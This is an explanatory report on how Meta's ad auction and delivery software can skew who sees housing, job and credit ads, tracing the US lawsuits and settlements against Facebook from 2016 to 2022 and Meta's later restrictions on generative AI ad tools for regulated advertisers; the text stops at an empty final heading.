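# Restricting AI ad tools in housing, employment, credit and other regulated advertising: does it prevent discrimination and deception?

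## How an online ad reaches its viewers

Online advertising platforms charge businesses to show ads to chosen groups of people. The largest include Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. An advertiser supplies an ad, a budget and a description of the audience it wants. The platform's software then chooses which of the people who fit that description will see the ad. Most public evidence about this process concerns Meta in the United States, where lawsuits and outside audits have revealed parts of how the system works.

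The regulated categories of advertising are housing, employment, credit and other finance, health, pharmaceuticals and politics, which all come under special laws or platform rules. Platforms give advertisers in these categories fewer tools through feature restrictions, which are rules that switch off a tool or option. Older restrictions removed ways of choosing an audience, such as by sex or postcode. Newer ones remove generative ad features, which use AI to write an ad's text or to create or alter its images and video.

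Restrictions on AI ad tools limit what an advertiser can do when setting up an ad. An employer who cannot limit a job ad's audience to men has one less way to discriminate, and a lender who cannot generate a picture of an invented happy customer has one less way to deceive. The harm occurs later, when one person sees a job ad and another never does, or when somebody believes a false promise. Whether the restrictions prevent that harm depends on what happens between the advertiser's choices and the ad reaching its viewers.

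### What the advertiser decides

When a delivery firm in Columbus, Ohio, advertises for drivers on Facebook, the firm creates the ad and Facebook delivers it. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), an early audit of Facebook's ad system, calls these stages ad creation and ad delivery.

An advertiser starts by declaring what kind of campaign it is creating. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a set of instructions for developers, requires every campaign submitted through Meta's programming interface to state whether it concerns housing, employment, financial products and services, or social issues, elections and politics. If none of these apply, the advertiser must declare "none". The firm declares employment, which triggers the restrictions.

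The label mainly restricts targeting, the advertiser's choice of who may see the ad. A shoe shop can pick users by age and sex, or ask Meta for people who resemble its existing customers. The delivery firm can do neither. Its audience must include all genders and all ages from 18 up, and cover at least a 15-mile radius around any place it names. It can still choose interests, but only from a list Meta has approved. (The political label doesn't restrict audience options.) Suppose the firm skips the interests and targets everyone within 15 miles of the city centre, which is about as neutral as targeting gets.

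The firm then prepares the creative, meaning the ad's image, video, headline and text. It can upload a photograph of one of its vans or, where the platform and ad category allow it, use a generative tool to make a picture. Meta distinguishes this generative software from the machine learning that determines which ad a person sees.

The firm also picks a goal and a budget. Meta uses the goal to decide which people get the ad. Meta's *Bidding overview* gives the example of an ad whose goal is app installations, which goes to people who are more likely to install the app. The firm wants applicants, so it chooses clicks on its application form as the goal, which tells Meta to look for people who click. The firm sets a budget of $500 for the week and submits the ad. It has little left to do once Meta's reviewers approve the ad.

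### What the platform decides

Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which targeted users see an ad. Meta makes this choice through an auction each time a user scrolls towards an ad space. Ads compete in the auction if their targeting includes that user, and the winner gets one impression.

Impressions are the number of times the platform shows an ad, and reach is the number of different people who see it. If 1,000 people each see the drivers' ad four times, it has 4,000 impressions and a reach of 1,000. Platforms try to avoid showing one person the same advertiser's ads in quick succession, as Ali and colleagues note, but repeats are normal. A fourth view is worth little to a job seeker who ignored the first three, so an ad can have equal impressions in two groups and still give fewer people in one of them a useful chance to see it.

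The highest bidder does not necessarily win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which Meta ranks the ads:

**total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The bid is the amount of money the advertiser offers for each action it wants, here a click on the form. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this particular user is to take that action. The product of the two is what showing the ad once to this user is worth to the advertiser. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, by Meta engineers (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), uses the term "advertiser bid" for the money value of an impression and adds to it a "quality bid" for the user's experience.

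Meta alone produces two of the three terms, the estimated action rate and the quality score. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), its models base the estimated action rate on the person's behaviour on and off Facebook, the content of the ad, the time of day, and past interactions between people and ads. The ad's content is therefore both what the viewer sees and data the software uses to predict who will respond. The quality score draws on feedback from people who view or hide the ad and on signs of low quality, such as sensational language.

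Meta, rather than the advertiser, mostly determines the bid. Under automatic bidding, the advertiser sets a budget and Meta chooses a bid for each user. Meta's *Bid Strategy* describes a basic option in which Meta raises the bid as needed to get results, and warns advertisers who choose it that they have no control over their costs. Meta also adjusts bids to pace spending, so that a week's budget does not run out on the first morning. The same ad can therefore enter two auctions an hour apart with different bids for similar people.

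Meta computes a separate bid for each person in each auction from predictions it does not disclose, and it does not tell the advertiser the bids or the cost of each user. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms. This is slightly overstated, because an advertiser can set a ceiling on its bids or a target for its average cost. Meta still chooses the bids under the ceiling, and it does not guarantee that it will meet the target.

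Meta's auction works the same way for ads that other software submits through Meta's programming interface as for ads from Meta's own tools, according to Meta's *Bidding*. Google's auction has a similar basic design. It ranks ads on Google's network of partner sites by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to *About the Display Network ad auction*.

### One auction in numbers

The figures here are invented, and far tidier than real ones. Suppose Meta bids $10 per click for the delivery firm and gives its ad a quality score of 0.05. From past behaviour, its models put the chance of a click at 0.020 for each man in the audience and 0.015 for each woman. The totals are:

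- for a man, 10 × 0.020 + 0.05 = 0.25
- for a woman, 10 × 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.20

A rival ad, say for a phone game, has a total of 0.22 for every viewer, so it loses every auction for a man and wins every auction for a woman. Only men see the job ad, even though the firm asked for everyone within 15 miles. The predictions differ by five clicks in a thousand, but each auction has one winner, so a small difference in predictions can produce a complete split in who sees the ad.

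Removing the option to target by sex leaves the totals at 0.25 and 0.20, because the firm was not using it. Without the image generator, the firm uploads its photograph of a van. If Meta's models predict the same response to the photograph, the totals again stay the same. If the photograph is duller and both predictions fall by a tenth, the totals drop to 0.23 and 0.185, and still only men see the ad.

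The firm would win the auction for women if their predicted rate rose above 0.017, the quality score above 0.07, or the bid above about $11.33. At a bid of $12, the totals are 0.29 for men and 0.23 for women, and the firm wins both. Between $8.50 and about $11.33, the same ad with the same targeting goes only to men, and below $8.50 the firm wins neither group. A firm with more money may therefore reach a more balanced audience than a poorer one without trying to.

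Withdrawing an image generator can change the predicted rates, since the prediction depends partly on the ad's image. Whether the gap between men and women narrows or widens depends on the picture the firm uses instead. A photograph of a woman at the wheel might raise the women's rate past the threshold, while one of a van and a football might lower it.

Real auctions produce less extreme results, because Meta makes predictions for individuals and the competition varies from moment to moment. Suppose instead that the best rival total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30. The firm then wins 75 per cent of its chances to reach a man and 50 per cent of its chances to reach a woman. If it has as many chances to reach men as women, men get 60 per cent of the impressions. This is a delivery skew, a difference between the make-up of the people who see an ad and that of the people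 who could have seen it.

A job ad can reach only men even when the platform's predictions are the same for men and women. If the firm's total is 0.25 for everybody, but other advertisers compete harder for women, so that the best rival total is 0.22 for a man and 0.27 for a woman, again only men see the job. Ali and colleagues described both causes, the platform's predictions and the market price of different users, and found skewed delivery on Facebook for real job and housing ads despite neutral targeting. Meta accepted in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) that people's interests and activity could affect how ads spread across demographic groups even where advertisers cannot target by age, gender or postcode.

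### Where a feature restriction acts

| Step | Who decides | What a feature restriction does there |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Advertiser declares it; Meta checks | The declaration triggers the restrictions |
| Targeting | Advertiser | Removes options directly |
| Creative | Advertiser, sometimes with generative tools | Removes the tools; the advertiser can still make the ad another way |
| Budget and bid | Advertiser sets the budget and any cap; Meta sets each bid | Bars one bidding tool, otherwise nothing |
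| Estimated action rate | Meta | Nothing, unless the creative changes |
| Quality score | Meta | Nothing, unless the creative changes |
| Auction | Meta | Nothing |

The bid multiplier, the only bidding tool in the table, lets an advertiser vary its bid within a single audience. Meta blocks it in the Special Ad Categories. Without that rule, the delivery firm could leave its targeting open to everyone but bid so little for some users that its ads would never reach them. The rule shows that Meta treats the bid as a possible means of exclusion, but it restricts only the advertiser, and Meta's automatic bids still vary from user to user.

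Meta has also taken measures further down the path, and these are changes to its own system and not feature restrictions in the sense used here. One concerns what the models may learn from. For housing, employment and credit ads to people in the United States and Canada, Meta says it looks for and removes model inputs that use traits such as the sex or age in a user's profile. Another is the Variance Reduction System (VRS), software that adjusts bids so that an ad's viewers match the audience that could have seen it more closely by sex and estimated race. In the example, multiplying the bid by 1.2 in the auctions for women would lift their total from 0.20 to 0.23, enough to beat the phone game. (The real software does not know an individual's sex and works from a summary of behaviour.)

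Meta built the VRS for housing ads under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, and later chose to extend it to job and credit ads. A real American job ad may therefore go through a correction that the example leaves out. Guidehouse, the outside firm that checked Meta's figures, reported in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that the settlement's term was due to end on 27 June 2026.

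### What the law forbids

Three American statutes cover most of the discrimination at issue. The Fair Housing Act applies to the sale and rental of homes, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to employment, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to lending. All three prohibit discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The housing law also covers disability and familial status, and the credit law also covers age and marital status, among other traits.

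Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer tells a platform to show a job only to men. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. For example, a minimum height for a desk job does not mention sex, but it excludes far more women than men and the work does not require it. Title VII explicitly allows disparate-impact claims, and the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them is disputed.

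The delivery firm asked to reach everybody, so on these facts it has not treated women differently, and there is no targeting for restrictions to correct. The platform's position depends on where its prediction came from. If the model used the sex that users entered in their profiles, a plaintiff could argue that the platform treated women differently because they were women. If it learned only from clicks, the natural argument is disparate impact, and the dispute becomes whether an accurate guess about who will click is enough justification.

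The Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms* describes its 2022 complaint alleging that the algorithms choosing who received housing ads relied in part on protected characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing. Removing those characteristics from the models' inputs largely addresses that complaint, but it does much less about differences between groups that the models can learn from people's behaviour.

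Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* policy bars advertisers from using the company's audience tools to wrongfully target or exclude people, and from putting discriminatory content in their ads. Our firm has complied fully with this policy and still reached only men.

Deception falls under a different statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Broadly, an ad is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that bears on the decision to buy, and the regulator need not prove intent. Because the violation lies in the claim, restricting an ad's content addresses deception more directly than it addresses discrimination. The auction still affects who sees the claim. If an ad for a fake debt-relief service is set to maximize clicks, the estimated action rate is highest for the people most likely to click on a promise of debt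 relief. The same calculation that kept the drivers' job ad from women therefore shows these people the false promise first. The quality score may counteract this if users report the ad or the software marks its language as sensational. An advertiser without the image generator can still write the same promise by hand.

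## The cases that led Facebook to restrict ad features, 2016 to 2022

The limits on the Columbus firm's targeting come from a series of US cases against Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. The early cases dealt with the menus advertisers used to choose an audience. By 2022 the government was also challenging the software that selects who within that audience sees an ad. None of the cases concerned tools that write text or make images.

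### ProPublica's test ad

In October 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, bought an ad through Facebook's ordinary advertising page. They aimed it at people looking for a home and used a menu of exclusions to remove anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes after the order. The reporters showed the menu to John Relman, a civil rights lawyer, who called it "massively illegal".

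ProPublica added a clarification that its reporters had placed the ad in Facebook's housing categories, but the ad did not offer a home. The test showed that the exclusion menu worked on an audience of house hunters and that Facebook's review approved the ad, but not that any landlord had used the menu.

Facebook replied that the affinity label did not represent race, because it did not ask users for their race and assigned the label from the pages and posts they had liked. It also gave an example of an innocent use, in which a company excludes the Hispanic group from an English campaign and compares the results with a Spanish one. But Facebook's own menu listed the label under "Demographics", which weakened this defence (the company said it would move the label). The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) later quoted a Facebook executive telling a conference panel in March 2016 that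 the ad system knew who was in "the African American demographic".

How closely a targeting category tracks race matters more than its name. If the people who like certain pages are mostly Black, a landlord who excludes them excludes mostly Black people. The same problem later arose with the delivery software.

ProPublica contrasted Facebook with the *New York Times*, which agreed to vet its housing ads after losing a fair-housing case over them. The *Times*'s software flags phrases such as "near churches", and its staff reject ads whose photographs show too many white people. Checking an ad's content suits a newspaper, where every reader gets the same page, but on Facebook an advertiser could submit a harmless picture of a flat and use the targeting menu to exclude people.

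### Promises and retests

In November 2016 Facebook said it would stop advertisers from using ethnicity as a filter for housing, job and credit ads, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). In February, Facebook's *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (2017) described steps to enforce its ban on discriminatory ads, including software to spot illegal ads and a form on which advertisers certified that they were obeying the law.

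ProPublica tested Facebook again in November 2017, buying dozens of rental housing ads that excluded Black people, Jews, people interested in wheelchair ramps and other groups. Facebook approved them. By then Facebook had renamed "ethnic affinity" as "multicultural affinity", but the Department of Justice alleges that the categories otherwise stayed the same. ProPublica also found more than two dozen companies that had aimed job ads only at younger people.

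Facebook then blocked advertisers from excluding people by race. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a Washington civil rights group, and three local housing organisations tested the remaining exclusion options by inventing housing companies and buying ads over several months, the last on 23 February 2018. They could still exclude "soccer moms", parents of teenagers, people interested in disabled parking permits and people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. The groups sued Facebook in New York on 27 March 2018. ProPublica (2018) ran its own tests around the same time. Facebook rejected a housing ad aimed specifically at African Americans, but let the reporters exclude people interested in Telemundo.

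The certification form appeared for some of the groups' attempts but not others. Diane Houk, their lead lawyer, pointed out that an advertiser could lie on it. She also explained that few victims had complained because people excluded by an advertiser never learn that the ad exists.

In a separate case in California, Facebook relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people publish through them. "Advertisers, not Facebook, are responsible" for an ad's content and targeting, it argued. That argument is harder to make about ad delivery, where Facebook chooses who sees an ad, than about exclusions that an advertiser picks from a menu.

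Washington State reached an agreement with Facebook before any of the private cases ended. The state attorney general's office had opened an investigation after ProPublica's first report, and investigators bought their own test ads. In July 2018, after 20 months, Facebook agreed to change its exclusion options within 90 days. The office said the agreement was legally binding only in Washington, although Facebook would make the changes nationwide.

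### The settlements of March 2019

In March 2019 Facebook settled five cases at once. *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Facebook and the other complainants, describes the allegations in each. The ACLU represented women in one of the cases. Two of the cases went to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles complaints of workplace discrimination.

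| Case | Filed | Discrimination alleged |
|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Facebook*, federal court in California | November 2016 | Race and national origin, in job, housing and credit ads |
| *Riddick v. Facebook*, federal court in California | November 2016 | Many protected traits, in various kinds of ads |
| *Communications Workers of America v. Facebook*, EEOC | January 2018 | Age, in job ads |
| *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Facebook*, federal court in New York | March 2018 | Race, national origin, sex, familial status and disability, in housing ads |
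| *Spees v. Facebook*, EEOC | September 2018 | Sex, in job ads |

Between them, the complainants objected to three ways advertisers could choose who saw an ad. Advertisers could include or exclude people by sex, age or interests linked to a protected trait, show an ad only within a small area drawn on a map, or use Lookalike Audience, a tool that finds people who resemble their existing customers.

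National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019), which settled the housing case, required Facebook to build a separate path through its ad-buying software. The agreement binds Facebook only for housing ads, but the settlements together put job and credit ads on the same path. Facebook had until 30 September 2019 to open the path in its main tool, and until the end of that year to apply limits at least as strict everywhere else, including its programming interface. The Columbus firm's declaration and the 15-mile radius that follows from it originated in this agreement.

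On the new path, advertisers could no longer target by age, sex or postcode. The 15-mile minimum radius was meant to address segregation, because in a segregated city a small circle can pick out one race as effectively as a tick-box. Under the agreement, the two sides could adjust the radius for housing ads if it proved irrelevant or ineffective for that purpose. Facebook also had to remove any interest category that described a protected group or seemed related to one. Advertisers could use the remaining categories only to include people, not to exclude them.

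Facebook kept Lookalike Audience for these ads but agreed that the tool would ignore several profile fields, including age, gender, relationship status, religious views and postcode. It could still use a person's profession, field of study and behaviour, such as the ads and pages they had engaged with, but not their membership of Facebook Groups. Facebook also agreed to stop using human models in the tool's marketing and to remove the reference to people who "look like" a customer from its name, which became Special Ad Audience.

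Facebook agreed to scan for undeclared housing ads with software, human reviewers or both, so an advertiser that did not declare its ad might still face the restrictions. Facebook also promised a page where anyone could search all current housing ads, including ads not targeted at them, which would help people who already suspected they were missing some.

The company paid the housing groups $1.95 million, gave them $500,000 in advertising credit and admitted no wrongdoing.

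### Why delivery stayed as it was

The complaints against Facebook concerned tools that advertisers used, and so did the 2019 settlement that followed. The National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook defined its subject as tools "by which advertisers select the potential audience", which did not include Facebook's own choice of who saw an ad.

The arrangements for checking the settlement were limited in the same way. The housing groups could place test ads, but only if they took steps to stop Facebook from publishing them, for example by scheduling them two weeks ahead and cancelling before then. Such a test can show whether advertisers can still choose an age filter, but not who would see the ad, because the ad never runs. Facebook also agreed to tell the groups which selection tools were available, but the settlement expressly excludes information about how advertisers used them.

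Both sides knew that the algorithms might be a problem. Facebook promised to study how the modified Lookalike tool affected delivery by gender, and to bring in academics and civil rights advocates to examine "unintended bias in algorithmic modeling". It also promised to consider any feasible reforms, but did not promise to adopt any. The groups negotiated without the delivery audit by Ali and colleagues, which came out the following month.

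The Department of Justice alleges that Facebook knew in 2018 that its delivery algorithms would reintroduce the bias even if it removed protected traits from the targeting menus and from Lookalike Audience. Meta denied all the government's allegations, and no court has tested this one. If the allegation is true, Facebook accepted limits on advertisers while expecting its own system to partly undo them.

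### HUD's charge against delivery

On 28 March 2019, nine days after the settlement went to court, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act. HUD is the federal agency that investigates housing discrimination, and it had opened its own case the previous August. Many of HUD's allegations concerned the menus. The ACLU (2019) said the same day that the settlement would already address many of the practices HUD had named.

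The settlement would not deal with ad delivery, which HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* treated as a separate phase that Facebook "alone" controls. HUD alleged that in this phase Facebook considered sex and close proxies for the other protected traits, such as the pages people visit, the apps they have, the places they go and the things they buy. HUD argued that grouping users by these signals inevitably recreates groups defined by protected traits, so the software works like an advertiser who discriminates on purpose.

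HUD also challenged Facebook's ad pricing. Facebook charged advertisers different amounts to show the same ad to different people, and a federal housing rule forbids charging different rates for housing ads because of a protected trait. According to an old Facebook help page that HUD quoted, the system would automatically spend more of the budget on men if they offered more and cheaper opportunities than women. The Columbus example showed the same effect when other advertisers bid more for women.

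In its charge, HUD explained how ad delivery could discriminate but gave little measurement of how often it did so. It wrote that housing ads reached audiences of tens of thousands who were nearly all men or nearly all women, but described no test that separated the advertisers' choices from Facebook's. HUD also overstated the problem when it said that an advertiser who deliberately targeted a neglected group would still fail to reach it, because the system generally won't deliver an ad to people predicted to ignore it. A higher bid can reach such a group, as the Columbus firm's does at $12, so HUD could accurately have said that reaching the group costs more.

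On 16 April 2019, Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court rather than by an administrative judge, which required the government to sue within 30 days. The two sides agreed to extend the deadline and then negotiated for more than three years.

### The Justice Department's complaint

The Justice Department sued Meta and filed a proposed settlement on the same day, 21 June 2022, so its allegations, which Meta denied, never went to trial. The department described the case as its first challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

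The Department of Justice challenged the old targeting menus, both versions of the Lookalike tool, and the delivery algorithms. It alleged that the 2019 changes to the menus had not fully worked. It said that in April 2021 advertisers could still target credit ads with options Facebook claimed to have removed, and that Facebook had no effective way to ensure that it identified housing ads. It also alleged that Facebook could easily reverse the changes.

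The government cited published tests of the Lookalike tool and its replacement, Special Ad Audience, in which an advertiser supplied a list of only men. Lookalike delivered the ad to an audience that was 99 per cent male. Special Ad Audience ignored gender, but its audience was still more than 95 per cent male. According to the complaint, Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing the protected traits from the inputs would not be enough.

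The government had run its own experiments on ad delivery. It picked two neighbouring towns in the New York area, one more than 60 per cent African-American and the other more than 90 per cent white. It randomly selected real ads for single-family homes in the two towns and placed more than 150 ads with an audience that lived near the towns but in neither. The audience had equal numbers of Black and white people, similar in income, age and sex. Facebook showed the ads more than 80,000 times, disproportionately showing ads for homes in the mostly white town to white users and ads for homes in the mostly Black town to Black users.

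This is much better evidence than HUD offered in 2019, because the government balanced the audience itself and left only the delivery to Facebook. The government said further tests ruled out the explanation that users had expressed an interest in living in one town or the other, and tests in other areas also found racial gaps. But the complaint describes the steering as "substantial and highly statistically significant" without giving percentages, so a reader can't judge how large it was.

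The complaint also explains how old targeting could affect new delivery. If a landlord excluded mothers from its ads in 2017, they could not click on those ads, while the people who saw them could. A model trained on that record would underestimate mothers' interest in housing and still show them fewer housing ads in 2020, after the exclusion option was gone. The government presented this as likely but did not measure it.

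The government argued both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It claimed that Facebook treated people differently by designing algorithms that could take sex, race and other protected traits into account. It also claimed that, even without an intent to discriminate, the algorithms kept some housing ads from people because of race, and that Facebook could have made money and shown relevant ads by less discriminatory means.

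### The terms of June 2022

The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which covers only housing ads, kept the 2019 targeting limits and required Meta to change how it delivers ads. Meta may not offer housing advertisers any targeting option that it determines describes a protected group or is related to one in meaning. To add an option, Meta must give the government 30 days to object, and it needs the court's approval if they can't agree. The targeting limits were due to lapse with the 2019 agreement's three-year term, around the end of 2022, but the new settlement could extend them until 2026.

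Meta agreed that by 31 December 2022 it would stop delivering housing ads targeted with its Special Ad Audience tool, and that it would not offer housing advertisers Lookalike Audience in its place. Three years earlier, the remedy had been to remove protected traits from the tool's inputs rather than withdraw it.

Removing a tool does not prevent discrimination in ad delivery, because the platform still has to choose who sees each ad. Meta instead agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who see an ad with its eligible audience. The settlement defines that audience as users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, so it excludes people who were not on the platforms during that time. The system corrects only for sex and estimated race or ethnicity, not for religion, disability or familial status, which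 the complaint had also raised.

The parties left the size of the reduction open and had until 16 December 2022 to agree on targets. If they failed, the settlement would lapse at the end of the year and the lawsuit could resume. If they succeeded, it would run for four years, with an outside reviewer checking Meta's figures and the court settling disputes. The US attorney in Manhattan promised in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* to continue the case if the changes fell short.

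That announcement also said the settlement would bring Meta's ad targeting and delivery under court oversight for the first time. Oversight of delivery was new, but the claim is too strong for targeting, because the same New York court had kept the power to enforce the 2019 agreement.

Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. Meta (2023) reported advertising revenue of $113.6 billion for 2022, about a million times the penalty, though that figure covers every kind of ad worldwide and American housing is a small part of it. The housing groups had received 17 times as much in cash in 2019. The complaint had also asked for damages, but the settlement gave none to the users whom Meta had allegedly kept from seeing housing ads. A fine this small is unlikely to deter anyone. Meta's larger risk was a trial over how its algorithms work, and it settled by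 giving up some control over them.

The court approved the settlement on 27 June 2022 and entered a final judgment. The Department of Justice and Meta had told the judge in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022) that approval did not require a ruling on the merits, only a finding that the settlement was fair, reasonable and not against the public interest. Meta disputed in the same document that the Fair Housing Act applied to its conduct, and the court did not have to decide that question.

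## The case for withholding features from regulated advertisers

The settlements of 2019 and 2022 forced Facebook to take targeting options away from housing, job and credit advertisers. In November 2023 Meta went further than either settlement required by withholding its new generative ad features from these advertisers and from those in politics, health, pharmaceuticals and finance.

Meta had been testing its generative AI ad tools, which make backgrounds, adjust images and rewrite an ad's text, with a small group since the spring, and in October it began opening them to more advertisers. According to The Star's *Meta bars political ads using generative AI tools* (2023), a Reuters report, Meta announced its bar on regulated advertisers in a note on its help pages only after Reuters had published the story. In the note, Meta said these advertisers "aren't currently permitted" to use the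 tools, and that keeping them out would help it understand the risks and "build the right safeguards".

### Why a platform would withhold a tool

Withholding a tool from advertisers prevents them from misusing it. Facebook had already tried leaving its exclusion menu in place while banning discrimination and asking advertisers to certify that they were obeying the law, but ProPublica still managed to buy rental ads that excluded Black people. Removing the menu stops both landlords who mean to discriminate and those who have never heard of the Fair Housing Act, without requiring Meta to tell them apart.

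A list of switched-off options is also easy to state and check. Deciding whether an ad is discriminatory takes judgement, but anyone can see whether its age setting covers everyone from 18 up. Meta's software enforces the audience limits by refusing campaigns that break them, which Meta calls a "hard error". An outsider can test such a rule by trying to place an ad and cancelling it before it runs, and the 2019 agreement let the housing groups check Facebook's compliance this way. Testing who sees an ad is much harder, because the tester has to pay for the ad to run and then find out the viewers' race or sex.

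The argument for caution is that releasing a harmful tool is worse than withholding a harmless one. If Meta withholds a harmless tool for a year, a letting agent spends longer writing ads. If it releases a harmful one, some people lose money or miss a home, and those who never saw the ad will not know to complain. Meta can also release a tool later, but it cannot easily undo the effects of a false ad. The company applies similar reasoning to elections. It blocks new political ads in the last week of a US campaign because opponents may not have time to contest a new claim, but it lets ads that have already run continue (Meta, 2026).

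AI ad tools can add claims the advertiser never made, which is some reason for caution even when the advertiser is honest. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* shows the software rewriting "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price" with phrases such as "an unbeatable price" and "high-quality options". This is ordinary puffery for a television, but if the software turned a lender's "low rates" into "unbeatable rates", the lender would be making a claim about its competitors that it might not be able to support. Meta gives no warranty that the generated text is accurate and leaves the checking to the advertiser.

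Meta may also have had a legal motive, though it did not state one. Facebook had argued in court that advertisers were responsible for an ad's content, and that argument is harder to make when Meta's own software wrote the sentence in question.

Caution justifies a pause more easily than a permanent ban, but a pause needs an end date or a condition for ending it. Meta's statement gave no date for lifting the restriction and no test the tools would have to pass.

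### What became of the 2023 bar

In September 2024, Rocha (2024), in *Implementing Generative AI API Features for Ads Creative*, announced on Meta's developer blog that outside software could use three of the tools: text generation, image expansion (which stretches a picture to fit different screens) and background generation. According to a footnote, the regulated categories and some countries "may not have immediate access to all" of the features. This is much weaker than the earlier wording, that advertisers are not permitted to use them, and it implies that some regulated advertisers could already use some tools.

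Swipe Insight's *Meta Launches Early Access Program for Advertisers* (2025) reported the same caveat for the same industries in May 2025, when Meta began giving a small share of advertisers early access to new tools. Meta was still consulting advertisers and outside policy groups about the risks. Meta's developer instructions for the three original tools, updated in June 2026, do not list any barred categories.

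Meta's instructions no longer include the blanket ban, and Meta has kept only a general freedom to withhold particular tools from particular industries. None of these documents lists which tools it is withholding, or from whom, so a lender in late 2026 would have to open the ad software to see which tools appear. The argument that restrictions are easy to state and check therefore applies well to the old targeting limits but no longer to the generative tools.

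How much a regulated advertiser loses also depends on which tool is withheld. Background generation works only for catalogue ads, which show products, so the Columbus delivery firm would have little use for it when hiring drivers. Text generation would be useful to almost any advertiser.

### What other platforms did

Of the rules in this table, only Meta's apply to housing, jobs or credit. The other companies restricted politics or had nothing to restrict.

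| Platform | Date | Rule | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | November 2023 | No generative ad features | Housing, employment, credit, politics and social issues, health, pharmaceuticals, finance |
| Meta | September 2024 | Access to some generative features may come later | The same, plus some countries |
| Meta | October 2025 | No ads in the European Union | Politics and social issues |
| Google | November 2023 | Blocks a list of political words as prompts; requires election ads to disclose realistic synthetic content | Politics |
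| TikTok | In force in November 2023 | No ads | Politics |
| X | November 2023 | None; it had no generative ad tools | None |

Google's filter checks the words an advertiser types, so it might allow a prompt for a cheering crowd outside a town hall, even though the picture would suit any candidate. Meta's bar applied to the whole campaign, whatever the prompt, provided that the advertiser had declared the category or Meta had detected it, so a candidate could not use the tools even to tidy up a plain blue background.

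Google's disclosure rule applies no matter whose tool made the image. Meyer (2023), in *Meta scrambles to stop political advertisers*, doubted that Google could enforce the rule during the 2024 elections, because image generators were improving so quickly.

### What the Special Ad Category label removes now

Meta's limits on audience targeting have lasted better than its ban on generative AI tools. The rules below, from the May 2026 version of its developer page, apply to ads for housing, employment and financial products. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' policies, captured Meta's help page for ordinary advertisers the same month, and that page described the same main limits.

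| Setting | What the advertiser can do |
|---|---|
| Age | Must include everyone from 18 up; credit advertisers in Europe may choose a range that fits local rules |
| Sex | Must include everyone |
| Place | Must cover at least 15 miles around any chosen city, address or pin in the US and Canada, or 15 kilometres in Europe; cannot choose postcodes, neighbourhoods or electoral districts, or exclude a place |
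| Interests | Can include interests from an approved list; cannot exclude any |
| Behaviour and demographics | Cannot use them |
| Lookalike and saved audiences | Cannot use them |
| The advertiser's own lists of people | Can include or exclude the people on them |

The limits also cover the forms that some ads use to collect replies. Job and finance advertisers cannot use these forms to ask for a person's age, gender, relationship status or location, according to a guide to the categories by Loomer, who writes a blog for Meta advertisers.

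A fixed list needs a new entry whenever the platform adds a new tool. In 2025 Meta introduced value rules, which let an advertiser raise or lower its bids by age, gender or location, according to Jon Loomer's *83 Changes to Meta Advertising in 2025* (2025). An employer could have used them, like the bid multiplier, to keep a job ad from women without targeting it to men. Meta does not offer value rules for housing, employment and credit campaigns, according to PPC Land's *Meta expands advertising features with targeted offers and value rules*, but someone had to notice the risk before Meta could exclude them.

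The limits also apply only to advertisers in the United States and to anyone advertising to people in the United States, Canada or certain European countries. Other advertisers can declare "none" and keep all the features, even when they are advertising a job or a flat. Meta first required the declaration for the United States in December 2019, then extended it to Canada a year later and to Europe a year after that.

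In January 2025 Meta replaced its credit category with one covering all financial products and services, including banking, investment and insurance. Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* gives the date as 14 January for ads submitted by other software, while its help page gives 21 January. The new category applies only to advertisers or audiences in the United States, and the financial category still covers only credit elsewhere.

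The wider category restricts some harmless targeting. A firm selling pensions to people near retirement must now set its audience to all adults. Its ads probably still go mostly to older people, because they are more likely to click and Meta's delivery software favours people who click. The restriction leaves Meta, rather than the firm, to choose who sees the ads.

### Two steps back

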